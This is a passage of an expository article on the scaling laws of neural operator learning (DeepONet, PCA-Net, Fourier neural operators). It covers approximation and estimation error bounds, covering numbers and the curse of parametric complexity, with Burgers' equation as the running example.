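# How the error of learned operators scales with training samples, parameters and network depth

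## Operators, the networks that learn them, and how their error is measured

In mathematics, an operator is a map whose input and output are both functions. Differentiation, for example, takes sin x to cos x. Many important operators in science come from partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which a quantity such as temperature, pressure or velocity changes in space and time. For a given equation, the initial state of a system determines its state at every later time, and the map from the initial state to a later one is called the equation's solution operator.

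Operator learning approximates such maps from examples, usually with a neural network. Subedi and Tewari (2025), in *Operator Learning*, treat it as regression in which the inputs and outputs are functions instead of numbers. A conventional solver starts from scratch for every new initial state, whereas a learned operator does most of its computation in training and needs little afterwards, at some loss of accuracy. Its error depends on the number of training examples, the size of the network and the number of layers. Much of the theory of operator learning concerns how fast the error shrinks as each of these grows.

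### A running example

Burgers' equation is a simple model of a viscous fluid moving along a line. If u(x, t) is the velocity at position x and time t, the equation reads

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x².

The second term on the left lets fast fluid catch up with slower fluid ahead of it, which steepens the velocity profile. The term on the right smooths the profile, more strongly when the viscosity ν is larger. The position x runs from 0 to 1, with the ends joined so that fluid leaving at 1 re-enters at 0. The operator G takes the initial condition u₀ (the velocity profile at time 0) to the profile at time 1. It is nonlinear, so doubling u₀ does not generally double the result.

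In *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) turned this into a learning problem that many later papers reuse. They set ν = 0.1, drew initial conditions at random, and computed each solution with a conventional solver on a grid of 8,192 points. By default, they trained on 1,000 input-output pairs and tested on 200.

Each u₀ is a random sum of sine and cosine waves with independent Gaussian coefficients. The coefficient of a wave with k periods has variance 625/(25 + 4π²k²)², which is 1 for the constant part, about 0.15 for one period, and 0.00004 for ten. These variances are the covariance eigenvalues of the input distribution. Although the inputs are formally infinite-dimensional, the variances fall so quickly that seven coefficients (the constant, plus the sines and cosines with one, two and three periods) account for more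 than 99 percent of the total variance.

### Three neural operators

An ordinary neural network maps one list of numbers to another. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually omits the nonlinearity. The weights and biases are the network's P parameters, and the number of layers is its depth L. Training adjusts the parameters by some form of gradient descent to reduce the average error on the n training pairs. Because a function is not a finite list of numbers, a neural operator needs additional components at its input and output.

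**DeepONet**, which Lu Lu and colleagues presented in *Learning nonlinear operators via DeepONet based on the universal approximation theorem* (2021), divides the work between two networks. Pick m fixed points, the sensors, and record the value of u₀ at each. The branch network takes these m numbers and returns q coefficients b₁, …, b_q. The trunk network never receives u₀. Its input is a location y, and its output is the q numbers t₁(y), …, t_q(y). The predicted solution at y is

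Ĝ(u₀)(y) = b₁(u₀) t₁(y) + … + b_q(u₀) t_q(y).

The functions t₁, …, t_q are the same for every input, and the branch network determines the coefficient of each one in the output. Boullé and Townsend, in *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023), suggest that DeepONet may owe some of its performance to its similarity to low-rank approximation, a classical technique that approximates a large matrix by a weighted sum of a few patterns. P is the total number of weights and biases in both networks. Depth is harder to summarize in one number, because the branch and trunk each have their own number of layers, and theorems often give the two very different depths.

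**PCA-Net** also builds its output from a fixed stock of shapes, but it computes the shapes before training starts. Bhattacharya, Hosseini and colleagues (2020), in *Model Reduction and Neural Networks for Parametric PDEs*, apply principal component analysis to the training inputs. This finds the function along which the inputs vary most, then the one at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. They do the same for the outputs. For the Burgers inputs above, the principal directions are, up to sampling noise, just the sine and cosine waves in order of frequency. Prediction then takes three steps:

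1. Project u₀ onto the first d_in input directions, which gives d_in coefficients.
2. Feed these to an ordinary network, which returns d_out coefficients.
3. Multiply each output direction by its coefficient and add up the results.

If we cut off the list of directions, the mean squared error of the truncated function equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the directions left out.

Only the network in the middle counts towards P. de Hoop, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Cost-Accuracy Trade-Off In Operator Learning With Neural Networks*, used three hidden layers of width w, so there are two w-by-w matrices between hidden layers, one matrix leading in and one leading out. With the biases this makes

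P = 2w² + w(d_in + d_out) + 3w + d_out.

At their largest width, 512, the first term alone is 524,288. The formula omits the stored principal directions, although they also come from the data and the method needs them to produce an output function. Three hidden layers and an output layer give a depth of L = 4 in the convention of Bhattacharya and colleagues, who count weight matrices; other authors count only the hidden layers.

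The **Fourier neural operator** (FNO) of Li and colleagues has no fixed stock of output shapes. It transforms the whole function several times over. First a small network, applied separately at each x, turns the single number u₀(x) into a longer list, 64 numbers in the Burgers experiment. The function now has 64 channels. Then come the Fourier layers, each of which does the following:

1. Take the Fourier transform of every channel, which splits it into waves of different frequencies.
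2. Keep the lowest frequencies (16 here) and discard the rest.
3. At each frequency kept, multiply the 64 Fourier coefficients by a trained 64-by-64 matrix of complex numbers.
4. Transform back, and add the layer's own input after multiplying it, point by point, by another trained 64-by-64 matrix.
5. Apply the nonlinear function at every point.

After four such layers a last small network, again working point by point, turns the 64 channels back into one number, the predicted velocity.

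Step 3 is a filter like an audio equaliser, except that it can also mix channels. A filter is enough to solve the heat equation, which has the smoothing term of Burgers' equation but not the steepening one, because the exact solution operator multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a fixed decay factor. In Burgers' equation, waves of different frequencies interact, and the FNO needs the nonlinear step to reproduce this. The nonlinear step also restores fine detail that the truncation removes. In a two-dimensional fluid problem, Li and colleagues found that cutting the true solution off at 20 frequencies produced an error of about 2 percent, while an FNO that kept only 12 frequencies per layer came within 1 percent of the true solution.

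The depth of a Fourier neural operator (FNO) is its number of Fourier layers. Most of the parameters are in the filters. With 16 retained frequencies and 64 channels, each layer's filter has 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 complex entries, compared with 4,096 entries in the pointwise matrix. Conventions differ on whether a complex entry counts as one parameter or two. The parameter count does not depend on the grid resolution, but it does depend on the spatial dimension, because the number of retained frequencies grows exponentially with dimension.

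### Test error

Write Ĝ for the trained network. For a single input, the error is the distance between the predicted and the true output function, normally the L² distance: square the difference at every x, integrate, and take the square root. The test error is the average of this distance over fresh inputs from the distribution that supplied the training inputs:

E = average over u₀ of ‖Ĝ(u₀) − G(u₀)‖.

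In practice, experimenters average over a held-out set, such as the 200 test pairs above. They tend to report the relative error, which divides each distance by the size ‖G(u₀)‖ of the true output. On Burgers' equation, the FNO's relative error was about 1.5 percent. Because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, a network can have a small test error and still fail on initial conditions rougher than any in its training set. The usual convergence rates do not cover that case.

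Theorists often prefer the average of the squared distance, which is easier to handle and is also what training commonly minimises. The choice changes the exponent. If

E = C n^(−a), then E² = C² n^(−2a).

The average of the squared distances is at least the square of the average distance, so a theorem that bounds the mean squared distance by a multiple of n^(−2a) also bounds the test error by a multiple of n^(−a). *Neural Scaling Laws of Deep ReLU and Deep Operator Network* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the approximation error unsquared and the generalisation error squared in adjacent columns of a table, so the exponents in a row are not directly comparable. All rates from here on are for the unsquared error; the exponent for the squared error is twice as large.

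A relation of the form E = C n^(−a) is a power law. Taking logarithms gives

log E = log C − a log n,

so on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes the points lie on a straight line of slope −a. Two points are enough to estimate it. Suppose the error is 0.08 with 100 training pairs and 0.02 with 1,600. The error has fallen by a factor of 4 while n has risen by a factor of 16, and a = log 4 / log 16 = 1/2. The constant C moves the line up or down without tilting it, which is why it makes no difference to the exponent in P whether a complex number counts once or twice.

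If the error falls as n^(-a) with the number of training samples n, halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many samples: 4 times as many when a = 1/2, 16 times when a = 1/4, and 1,024 times when a = 1/10.

### Where the error comes from

de Hoop and colleagues list four sources of error in a learned operator: discretisation, the limited size of the network, the finite amount of data, and imperfect training.

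Discretisation error arises because a computer stores a function as values on a grid. A network designed for one grid can become much less accurate when the grid changes. In the Burgers experiment of Li and colleagues, the relative error of a conventional convolutional network rose from 0.096 on 256 points to 0.324 on 8,192, even though it was trained and tested on the same grid each time. The FNO's error stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 across these grids. For architectures like the FNO, discretisation matters little once the grid is fine enough to resolve the functions, so de Hoop and colleagues ignore it.

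The other three fit into one inequality. Let G_P be the network with P parameters that comes closest to the true operator G, let G_(P,n) be the network of that size with the best fit to the n training pairs, and let Ĝ be the network that training actually delivers. With the distance between two operators taken as the average distance between their outputs,

‖Ĝ − G‖ ≤ ‖G_P − G‖ + ‖G_(P,n) − G_P‖ + ‖Ĝ − G_(P,n)‖.

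The first term on the right is the approximation error. It would remain even with unlimited data, and only a larger or better-designed network reduces it. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the network is chosen by its performance on n examples rather than on all inputs. The third is the optimisation error, which arises because the training loss has many local minima and gradient descent may stop at one that is not the lowest.

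Theory covers some of these terms much better than others. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that their theorem, like most results in this area, proves that a good network exists but leaves open whether training finds it. De Hoop and colleagues likewise fixed standard training settings and focused on network size and data, though they flagged cases where the training itself seemed to limit accuracy.

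The approximation error depends on P and the estimation error on both n and P, so parameter counts and sample sizes have separate rates, but each can distort measurements of the other. For example, suppose the invented numbers above also included a constant approximation error of 0.01, as would happen if n grew while the network stayed the same size. The two errors would become 0.09 and 0.03, and the apparent exponent would drop from 0.50 to 0.40. With still more data, the curve would flatten. Trusting a measured slope therefore requires evidence that the other sources of error were small over the range of the plot.

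### Covering numbers

The estimation error depends on how many candidate networks must be told apart using the training data. The weights vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates, but those that differ by less than the desired accuracy can be treated as the same. The covering number of a set at radius r, which makes this count precise, is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain the set.

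A square with sides of length 1 can be covered by 8 × 8 = 64 discs of radius r = 0.1, because each disc contains a small square with sides of 0.141, and eight of those in a row span a side of the large square. At least 32 discs are needed, because each has an area of only 0.0314. The covering number, which is the smallest number of discs that covers the square, therefore lies between 32 and 64. For r = 0.05, the same two arguments give 128 and 225. The growth rate matters more than the exact value. Halving the radius multiplies the number of discs by about four, so the covering number of a square grows like r^(−2).

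The exponent 2 is the dimension of the square. Liu and colleagues state the general result that a cube in d dimensions needs at most C r^(−d) balls, where C depends on d and the size of the cube. The logarithm of the covering number is the metric entropy, here roughly d log(1/r). In base 2, it is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to locate a member of the set to within r. For example, identifying which of 64 discs contains a given point takes six answers.

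The definition also applies when the members are functions, with the L² distance between them, or operators, with the average distance between their outputs. The metric entropy of a class of operators measures how much information the n training pairs must supply to identify one operator to accuracy r.

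## How error falls with the number of parameters

The error of a network with P parameters cannot fall below its approximation error, however much data it is trained on. For ordinary functions, mathematicians know fairly precisely how the approximation error depends on P. The bounds for operators use the same construction as the bounds for functions, applied to many more variables.

A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A ReLU network can approximate a Lipschitz function f of D variables, each between 0 and 1, to within ε everywhere by using the values of f on a grid with a spacing of about ε. Because f changes by only about ε from one grid point to the next, these values determine it to the required accuracy. The network has one small subnetwork per grid point, which outputs a bump centred there, and a last layer that adds up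 the bumps, weighted by the values of f at those points. There are about ε^(−D) grid points, and the number of parameters per bump grows only like log(1/ε). Apart from logarithms, the total number of parameters P is therefore about ε^(−D), and the error falls as P^(−1/D).

At ε = 0.1, the grid has 100 points when D = 2 and ten billion when D = 10. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness reduces the number of parameters needed to about ε^(−D/r) for a function with r bounded derivatives, but D stays in the exponent however the weights are arranged. Lanthaler and Stuart (2023), in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning*, derive a lower bound from earlier work by Yarotsky. For every D, there is a function with r derivatives that no ReLU network can approximate to within a small error ε using fewer than ε^(−γD/r) nonzero parameters, where γ is a positive constant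 independent of D.

### A DeepONet for any Lipschitz operator

An operator takes a whole function as its input, so the input has no fixed dimension D. Liu and colleagues therefore represent the input function by finitely many of its values, and use more values when higher accuracy is required.

Suppose the input functions are defined on a cube of dimension d₁ and the output functions on a cube of dimension d₂. Both dimensions are 1 for Burgers' equation. All these functions are bounded and Lipschitz, with fixed constants. The operator G is also Lipschitz, meaning that two outputs differ at any point y by at most a fixed multiple of the L² distance between their inputs. The goal is to keep the error at or below ε for every input and at every y, which requires more than a small test error.

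1. Place about ε^(−d₂) grid points y₁, y₂, … in the output domain and let the trunk network produce a bump t_k(y) at each. Since every output function is Lipschitz, the sum of the bumps, weighted by the true output values G(u)(y_k), is close to G(u) everywhere.
2. The branch network now has to supply the numbers G(u)(y_k). For a fixed k, this is a functional, a map from a function u to a single number, and it is Lipschitz because G is.
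3. Cover the input domain with balls of radius proportional to ε and put a sensor at the centre of each. This takes m ≈ ε^(−d₁) sensors. Since u is Lipschitz, their readings determine u, and with it the value of the functional, to within about ε.
4. Treat the m readings as m separate variables. Each functional becomes an ordinary Lipschitz function of m variables, and the grid of bumps works again with D = m. It uses about (√m/ε)^m bumps, where the factor √m allows for the long diagonals of cells in m dimensions.

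The fourth step accounts for almost all of the parameters. Ignoring constants and the factor √m, there are 10 sensors and 10^10 bumps when d₁ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Halving ε gives 20 sensors with 20 grid values each, or about 10^26 bumps. With d₁ = 2 and ε = 0.1, there are 100 sensors and 10^100 bumps. The dimension of the output domain, d₂, hardly matters because it only multiplies the total by ε^(−d₂).

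Adding up the pieces gives

log P ≈ C ε^(−d₁) log(1/ε).

To turn this into a rate, take logarithms once more. For small ε, log log P is close to d₁ log(1/ε), so log(1/ε) is proportional to log log P. Substituting this and solving for ε gives the approximation error of the construction:

ε ≈ C′ (log P / log log P)^(−1/d₁).

This rate is extremely slow. If d₁ = 2 and the constant is ignored, a million parameters give log P / log log P = 13.8/2.63 = 5.26, and raising this to the power −1/2 gives 0.436. With a billion parameters, the ratio is 20.7/3.03 = 6.84, which gives 0.382. A thousand times as many parameters therefore cut the error by about 12 percent, whereas a power law with an exponent of 1/10 would halve it. Under the logarithmic rate, halving the error of the million-parameter network takes about 5 × 10^41 parameters.

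Step 3 causes the problem because m grows as ε shrinks. If a fixed number of coefficients describes every input, m can stay fixed and the error follows a power law in P, as a later section explains.

Liu and colleagues argue that their general rate is close to optimal. They cite a 1997 theorem by Mhaskar and Hahm that the error for Lipschitz functionals falls no faster than (log N)^(−1/d₁), where N is the number of neurons. But that theorem applies to two-layer networks with an infinitely smooth activation function, so on its own it does not rule out a better rate for deep ReLU networks.

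### The curse of parametric complexity

Lanthaler, Mishra and Karniadakis (2021), in *Error estimates for DeepOnets*, gave a heuristic argument that approximating general Lipschitz operators to error ε requires networks whose size grows exponentially in 1/ε. Lanthaler and Stuart later proved this and named the effect the curse of parametric complexity.

Their theorem has two assumptions. One is that the set of inputs contains an infinite-dimensional cube, meaning all functions of the form

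u = A (y₁e₁ + 2^(−α) y₂e₂ + 3^(−α) y₃e₃ + …).

Here A is a constant, e₁, e₂, … are fixed functions such as sine and cosine waves, and each y_j can take any value between 0 and 1. The decay rate α must exceed 1. The cube has infinitely many dimensions, and its sides get shorter as j increases. Sets of functions defined by the usual smoothness conditions contain such cubes. For example, if the distance between two inputs is their largest pointwise difference, the set of functions with ρ bounded derivatives on a d-dimensional domain contains one for every α above 1 + ρ/d.

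The other assumption is that the method first uses a linear map to reduce the input to a finite list of numbers and then applies a ReLU network. DeepONet and PCA-Net both have this form at any single output point.

Under these conditions, for every r and every δ > 0, there is an r-times differentiable functional that is hard in the following sense. Once ε is small enough, every network within ε of it on all inputs satisfies

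P ≥ exp(c ε^(−1/((α+1+δ)r))).

The error therefore decays no faster than (log P)^(−(α+1+δ)r), up to a constant. More derivatives raise the power of the logarithm, but no finite number turns the bound into a power of P.

The proof takes the curse of dimensionality for ordinary functions and lets D grow. Vary only y₁, …, y_D and set the other coordinates to zero. These inputs form a D-dimensional box, and on this box the neural functional is simply a ReLU network of D variables, at most 4D times as large as the original one. Yarotsky's result supplies a function on the box that is hard to approximate. Because the box gets narrower in its later directions, the hard function must shrink to keep its derivatives bounded, which weakens the lower bound to roughly

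P ≥ (D^((1+α)r) ε)^(−γD/r).

For any fixed D, this bound is a power of 1/ε. But D can vary with ε, and choosing it so that D^((1+α)r) ε = 1/e turns the bound into exp(γD/r), where D grows as ε^(−1/((1+α)r)). With r = 1 and α = 2, for instance, the box has about 7 dimensions at ε = 0.001 and about 72 at ε = 0.000001. To get one functional that is hard at every accuracy, instead of a new one for each D, Lanthaler and Stuart take a weighted sum of the hard functionals for all D.

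The FNO applies its nonlinear function at every point x and never reduces the input to a finite list, so it does not fit the second assumption. But on a computer it works on a grid, and with M grid points along each of d axes, it is equivalent to a ReLU network at most about M^(2d) times as large. Lanthaler and Stuart conclude that for some operators an accurate FNO needs either exponentially many parameters or an exponentially fine grid.

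Their lower bound and the error of the DeepONet construction are both powers of log P, but the exponents differ. For inputs with one bounded derivative on a two-dimensional domain, α can be just above 1.5. The theorem with r = 1 then allows an error that falls almost as fast as (log P)^(−2.5), whereas the construction achieves about (log P)^(−0.5). The comparison is rough because the two results measure the distance between inputs differently, but the gap is wide, and Lanthaler and Stuart name sharp rates as an open question.

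### Counting bits instead of parameters

*Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (Lanthaler, 2024) closes most of this gap by measuring a network's size in bits of storage. B bits can represent at most 2^B different networks. If every operator in some class lies within ε of one of these networks, balls of radius ε around them cover the class. So B is at least the metric entropy of the class at radius ε, whatever the architecture or activation function.

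The metric entropy of Lipschitz functionals is very large. If M inputs all lie at least 6ε apart, we can define a hat around each one, a functional that equals 3ε at that input and falls steadily to zero at a distance of 3ε. Including or omitting each hat independently gives 2^M Lipschitz functionals, and any two of them differ by 3ε at some input. A ball of radius ε can therefore contain only one of them, so the metric entropy is at least M.

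M is itself exponentially large. For inputs with s square-integrable derivatives on a d-dimensional domain, the number of inputs that fit at this separation grows at least as fast as exp(c ε^(−d/s)), which gives

B ≥ exp(c ε^(−d/s)).

When s = 1, the exponent of 1/ε is d, the same as in the DeepONet construction apart from the factor log(1/ε). If every parameter takes 32 bits, P = B/32, which satisfies essentially the same bound. So for inputs with only one derivative, a rate of about (log P)^(−1/d₁) is close to the best possible for the worst Lipschitz operator.

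Counting bits also resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. With specially designed "super-expressive" activation functions, a network can approximate any Lipschitz operator to within an error ε using a number of parameters that grows only as a power of 1/ε. For ordinary functions, some smooth activation functions even let a network of fixed size reach any accuracy. Lanthaler's bound also covers these networks. They have few parameters, but storing them precisely enough takes exponentially many bits, so such small parameter counts are not achievable in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

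The bounds so far are for the error on the worst input, whereas the test error is an average. The curse also holds for the average error, but with a different exponent. Suppose the inputs have independent random coefficients along their principal directions, and the standard deviation of the j-th coefficient (the square root of the j-th covariance eigenvalue) falls no faster than j^(−α). Lanthaler shows that achieving an average error of ε over the class of Lipschitz functionals then requires at least exp(c ε^(−1/(α+1))) bits.

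The random initial conditions in the Burgers experiment satisfy this with α = 2, so for the hardest Lipschitz functionals on those inputs, the average error can fall no faster than (log B)^(−3). Between a million and a billion bits, (log B)^(−3) drops by 70 percent, and its slope on a log-log plot changes only from −0.22 to −0.14. Over that range it is hard to distinguish from a power law with an exponent of about 0.18, so an error curve that looks straight over three orders of magnitude does not by itself rule out a logarithmic rate.

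Hard operators are the norm in a topological sense. Lanthaler proves that, for any fixed sequence of architectures of growing size, the error for a generic Lipschitz functional falls at best logarithmically. "Generic" here means that the exceptions form a meagre set, which is roughly the topological counterpart of a set with probability zero. For the FNO, the result holds for the number P of real-valued parameters, provided that no weight exceeds exp(P). If the inputs have s derivatives, the error for a generic Lipschitz functional cannot fall as fast as (log P)^(−γ) for any γ greater than s/d. This version assumes exact Fourier transforms, so using a very fine grid no longer avoids the bound.

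### Equations that need far fewer parameters

The solution operators of differential equations are not generic. Lanthaler and colleagues proved for four of them that the size of a DeepONet can grow as a mere power of 1/ε, which means that the error follows a power law in P. The four equations are quite different in character:

- an ordinary differential equation with a nonlinear term and an external force, such as a driven pendulum;
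- a linear elliptic equation, where the input is a diffusion coefficient that varies in space;
- the Allen–Cahn equation, which combines diffusion with a nonlinear reaction term;
- a scalar conservation law, the type of equation that Burgers' equation becomes without viscosity.

Their analysis bounds the errors from the sensors, the branch network and the trunk functions separately. The sensor and trunk errors depend on how fast the covariance eigenvalues of the inputs and outputs decay. A general Lipschitz operator would require a branch network of exponential size, so the proofs use special properties of each equation to bound the branch error.

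Lanthaler and Stuart trace most such results to two such properties. Some solution operators are holomorphic, meaning that convergent power series represent them; a later section covers these. Others have an efficient conventional solver that a network can imitate. If the number of arithmetic steps the solver needs to reach accuracy ε grows as a power of 1/ε, and a small subnetwork can carry out each step, then the network's size also grows as a power of 1/ε. Researchers have used arguments specific to single equations for both the FNO and DeepONet.

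The viscous Burgers' equation of the running example has an explicit solution formula. The Cole–Hopf substitution u = −2ν (∂φ/∂x)/φ turns it into the heat equation for φ, which can be solved with a filter. Lanthaler and Stuart point to earlier DeepONet bounds that use this formula. If the Burgers operator were known only to be Lipschitz, the logarithmic rate would apply, but the formula allows a much smaller network.

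Lanthaler and Stuart also found a further kind of structure, in the Hamilton–Jacobi equations of mechanics and optimal control:

∂u/∂t + H(x, ∇u) = 0.

Here H is a known function of the position x and the slope g = ∇u. The classical method of characteristics solves the equation along moving points. Start at x₀, with the slope g₀ = ∇u₀(x₀) and the value z₀ = u₀(x₀), and follow

dx/dt = ∂H/∂g,  dg/dt = −∂H/∂x,  dz/dt = g · ∂H/∂g − H.

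At time t, z is the solution's value at the point x. In d dimensions, this motion maps 2d + 1 numbers to 2d + 1 numbers by the same rule for every initial condition. A network can therefore learn an ordinary function of 2d + 1 variables, however complicated u₀ is.

The HJ-Net architecture records position, slope and value at a grid of points and applies one ReLU network to each triple. It then discards points that crowd together and fits local polynomials to the rest to recover a function. If H has r + 1 derivatives and the initial conditions have r, with r at least 2, reaching accuracy ε takes about ε^(−d/r) grid points and ε^(−(2d+1)/r) log(1/ε) parameters. Ignoring the logarithm, the error falls as P^(−r/(2d+1)). For d = 2 and r = 2 the exponent is 2/5, so going from a million to a billion parameters cuts the error by 94 percent, compared with 12 percent under the general bound.

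This works only until characteristics cross. For example, when H = g²/2 in one dimension, the slope obeys Burgers' equation without viscosity, and the characteristics are the straight lines x = x₀ + t g₀. If u₀ = sin x, these lines are x = x₀ + t cos x₀. They first cross at t = 1, when fast fluid catches up with slow fluid, so the theorem covers only earlier times. The exponent also still depends on the number of spatial dimensions, d, so the ordinary curse of dimensionality remains for large d.

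HJ-Net also depends on knowing the equation. Its proposed training data are simulated characteristics, whereas DeepONet and the FNO learn from pairs of input and output functions. Nobody has a general criterion for which operators small networks can approximate. Lanthaler and Stuart observe that there is none for conventional numerical methods either.

All the upper bounds above, for single equations and for Lipschitz operators in general, prove that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. In the bump construction, the last layer of the branch network stores values of the true functional at a grid of inputs, so choosing these weights requires knowing the operator at exponentially many inputs beforehand. Gradient descent starts from random weights and uses only n examples, and Lanthaler and colleagues explicitly leave its errors out of their analysis. The lower bounds also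 apply to trained networks, because they hold for every choice of weights.

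## From covering numbers to rates in the number of samples

A network can closely match its n training pairs by chance and still make large errors on new inputs. This is more likely when training chooses from a larger class of networks. The standard bound on the test error accounts for this risk through the covering number, which is the smallest number of networks needed to come within a small tolerance of every network in the class.

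Liu and colleagues carry out the argument for DeepONet. Their n input functions are independent draws from one distribution. For each input, the data contain the values of the output function at n_y random points, each with independent noise of standard deviation at most σ. The true outputs lie between −β and β, and a final step clips the predictions to the same range. Liu and colleagues also assume that training finds the network with the smallest average squared error on the data, so the optimisation error is zero.

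### From one network to a whole class

Leave out the noise at first, and fix one network before looking at any data. Its squared error on a random input, averaged over the output domain, lies between 0 and R = 4β². Write e for the average of this squared error over all inputs, and ê for its average over the n training inputs. A concentration inequality limits how far an average of independent terms can stray from its mean. A standard one gives

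probability that ê < e/2 ≤ exp(−ne/(8R)).

With R = 1, e = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this probability is about 4 in a million. A network with a large error on new inputs therefore almost never has only half that error on the training inputs.

Now take a list of N networks. The probability that at least one of them is lucky in this way is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − p, every network on the list satisfies

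e ≤ 2ê + 8R (log N + log(1/p))/n.

Because this holds for all N networks at once, it also holds for the one that training selects using the data. N matters only through its logarithm. With R = 1, p = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the last term is 0.015 for a million networks and 0.026 for a trillion.

Networks with continuous weights form an infinite class, so the list has to be a cover, meaning a finite set of networks such that every network in the class differs from one of them by at most θ at every input and output point. Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), replacing a network with its nearest neighbour in the cover changes its squared error by at most 4βθ. Liu and colleagues set θ = 1/n, which makes the change negligible. Then log N is the metric entropy of the class at a radius of about 1/n.

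That leaves the training error ê. The trained network fits the data at least as well as any other network in the class. One of the others is the approximating network from the previous section, which is within ε of the true operator on every input. So ê is at most ε², and

E² ≤ C (ε² + log N / n).

The first term comes from the approximation error and the second from the estimation error. Liu and colleagues prove a version for the average over training sets, with ε² multiplied by 4 and log N / n by 19β².

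An average of n random terms usually fluctuates by a multiple of n^(−1/2). The second term has 1/n instead because the bound compares e with 2ê rather than ê. Squared errors between 0 and R with mean e have a variance of at most Re, so their average over n inputs fluctuates by at most about √(Re/n), which shrinks as e does. When e exceeds 4R/n, this fluctuation is less than e/2, so e is typically less than 2ê.

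Subedi and Tewari judge a learned operator by its excess risk, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best operator in the class. Because of the factor in front of ε², however, the bound does not show that the excess risk vanishes for a network of fixed size, since up to 4ε² can remain however large n becomes. The bound gives a rate only if P grows with n, so that ε shrinks too.

### Noise and the number of output points

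With noisy data, the network that fits best partly fits the noise. For any network fixed in advance, positive and negative noise values nearly cancel over the n × n_y measurements. Among N networks, though, some will have errors that happen to line up with the noise. Let η be the root-mean-square error of the trained network on the training inputs. Liu and colleagues show that the alignment is at most about ση √(log N / (n n_y)), which leads to an inequality with η on both sides:

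η² ≤ a + 2bη.

Here a is essentially ε², and b is a multiple of σ √(log N / (n n_y)). Completing the square gives η² ≤ 2a + 4b². The noise therefore adds a multiple of σ² log N / (n n_y) to the bound:

E² ≤ C (ε² + (σ²/n_y + β²) log N / n).

Only the noise term shrinks with the number of output points. Measuring the same output function at more points averages out measurement error but gives no information about how the operator acts on other inputs. If σ = β, going from one point per function to a hundred reduces the bracket from 2β² to 1.01β², and further points reduce it very little, whereas each doubling of n halves the whole estimation term. Dividing by n_y also requires the noise to be independent from point to point; an instrument error that shifted an entire output function up or down would not average out.

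When the training data come from an accurate numerical solver, σ is close to zero. The noise term then nearly disappears, but the β² term remains, so the bound still falls at the same rate with n.

### How large a class of ReLU networks is

To use the bound, we need log N for a specific class of networks. Rounding every weight to a multiple of a small step h gives a cover, whose radius depends on how far the rounding can move the output.

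Suppose the network has L layers of width w, no weight is larger than κ in size, and the inputs are at most 1. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. A matrix of weights can increase it, because each new entry adds up w old ones, each multiplied by up to κ. A layer can therefore magnify a difference by up to κw, and a rounding error in the first layer passes through L − 1 more. Adding up the contributions of all layers gives

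change in output ≤ h L (w + 2)(κw)^(L−1).

To keep the change below θ, h must be θ divided by the other factors on the right. Each weight then has about 2κ/h possible values. If the network is sparse, the positions of its P nonzero weights also vary, but there are at most about (Lw²)^P ways to place them. Multiplying the possibilities and taking the logarithm gives

log N ≤ P [log(Lw²) + log(2κ/h)].

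Since log(1/h) contains (L − 1) log(κw), the metric entropy grows like P × L, apart from logarithms of the width, the weight size and 1/θ. The factor P comes from choosing every weight separately. A deeper network can magnify rounding errors more, so each weight needs more digits, which gives the factor L.

For example, take width 100, weights of at most 1 and θ = 0.001. With four layers, h has to be about 2.5 × 10^(−12), and the logarithm of the number of values per weight is 27. With eight layers, h falls to about 10^(−20) and the logarithm rises to 47. (A later section deals with what depth gives in return.)

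For a DeepONet, Liu and colleagues cover the branch and trunk networks separately and combine the covers, so the two entropies add. P is then the total number of nonzero weights in the two networks.

The same approach works for other architectures. *From Spectral Methods to Sample Complexity Bounds for Fourier Neural Operators* (Chandramoorthy, Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek, 2026) shows that an FNO with w channels on a d-dimensional domain, keeping frequencies up to k along each axis, has at most 5(2k + 1)^d L w² parameters. With k = 12, moving from one spatial dimension to two multiplies this count by 25, and the number of samples needed for the same estimation term rises accordingly. The paper combines an entropy bound for this class with FNOs that imitate a numerical solver to obtain power laws for several fluid and diffusion equations, which a later section covers.

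### Choosing the network size for ordinary functions

A larger network lowers the approximation term and raises the estimation term. The guarantee is best when P makes the two terms about equal.

For an ordinary function of D variables with s bounded derivatives, accuracy ε takes about ε^(−D/s) parameters. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound on the squared error is

ε² + ε^(−D/s)/n.

The terms are equal when ε^(2 + D/s) = 1/n. The squared error then falls as n^(−2s/(2s+D)), so the error falls as n^(−s/(2s+D)). Liu and colleagues trace the squared-error rate to work by Schmidt-Hieber (2020).

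Take s = 1, D = 2 and n = 10,000. The squared approximation error is 1/P and the estimation term is P/n:

| Parameters P | 1/P | P/n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

The best choice is P = 100, which gives an error of about 0.14. As n increases, the best P grows like √n and the error falls as n^(−1/4). With D = 10, the exponent drops to 1/12, and halving the error takes 4,096 times as many samples instead of 16. For very smooth functions (large s), the exponent is close to 1/2. The rate n^(−1/2) is called the Monte Carlo rate because the error of an average over n random samples falls at that rate.

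The calculation works for any class of targets. If the approximation error falls as P^(−a), the bound on the test error falls as n^(−a/(2a+1)). An approximation exponent of 1/2 gives a sample exponent of 1/4, and an approximation exponent of 2 gives 2/5. This argument never gives a sample exponent above 1/2, however fast the approximation error falls.

In all these cases the best P is smaller than n, but practitioners usually train networks with many more parameters than samples.

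### Lipschitz operators

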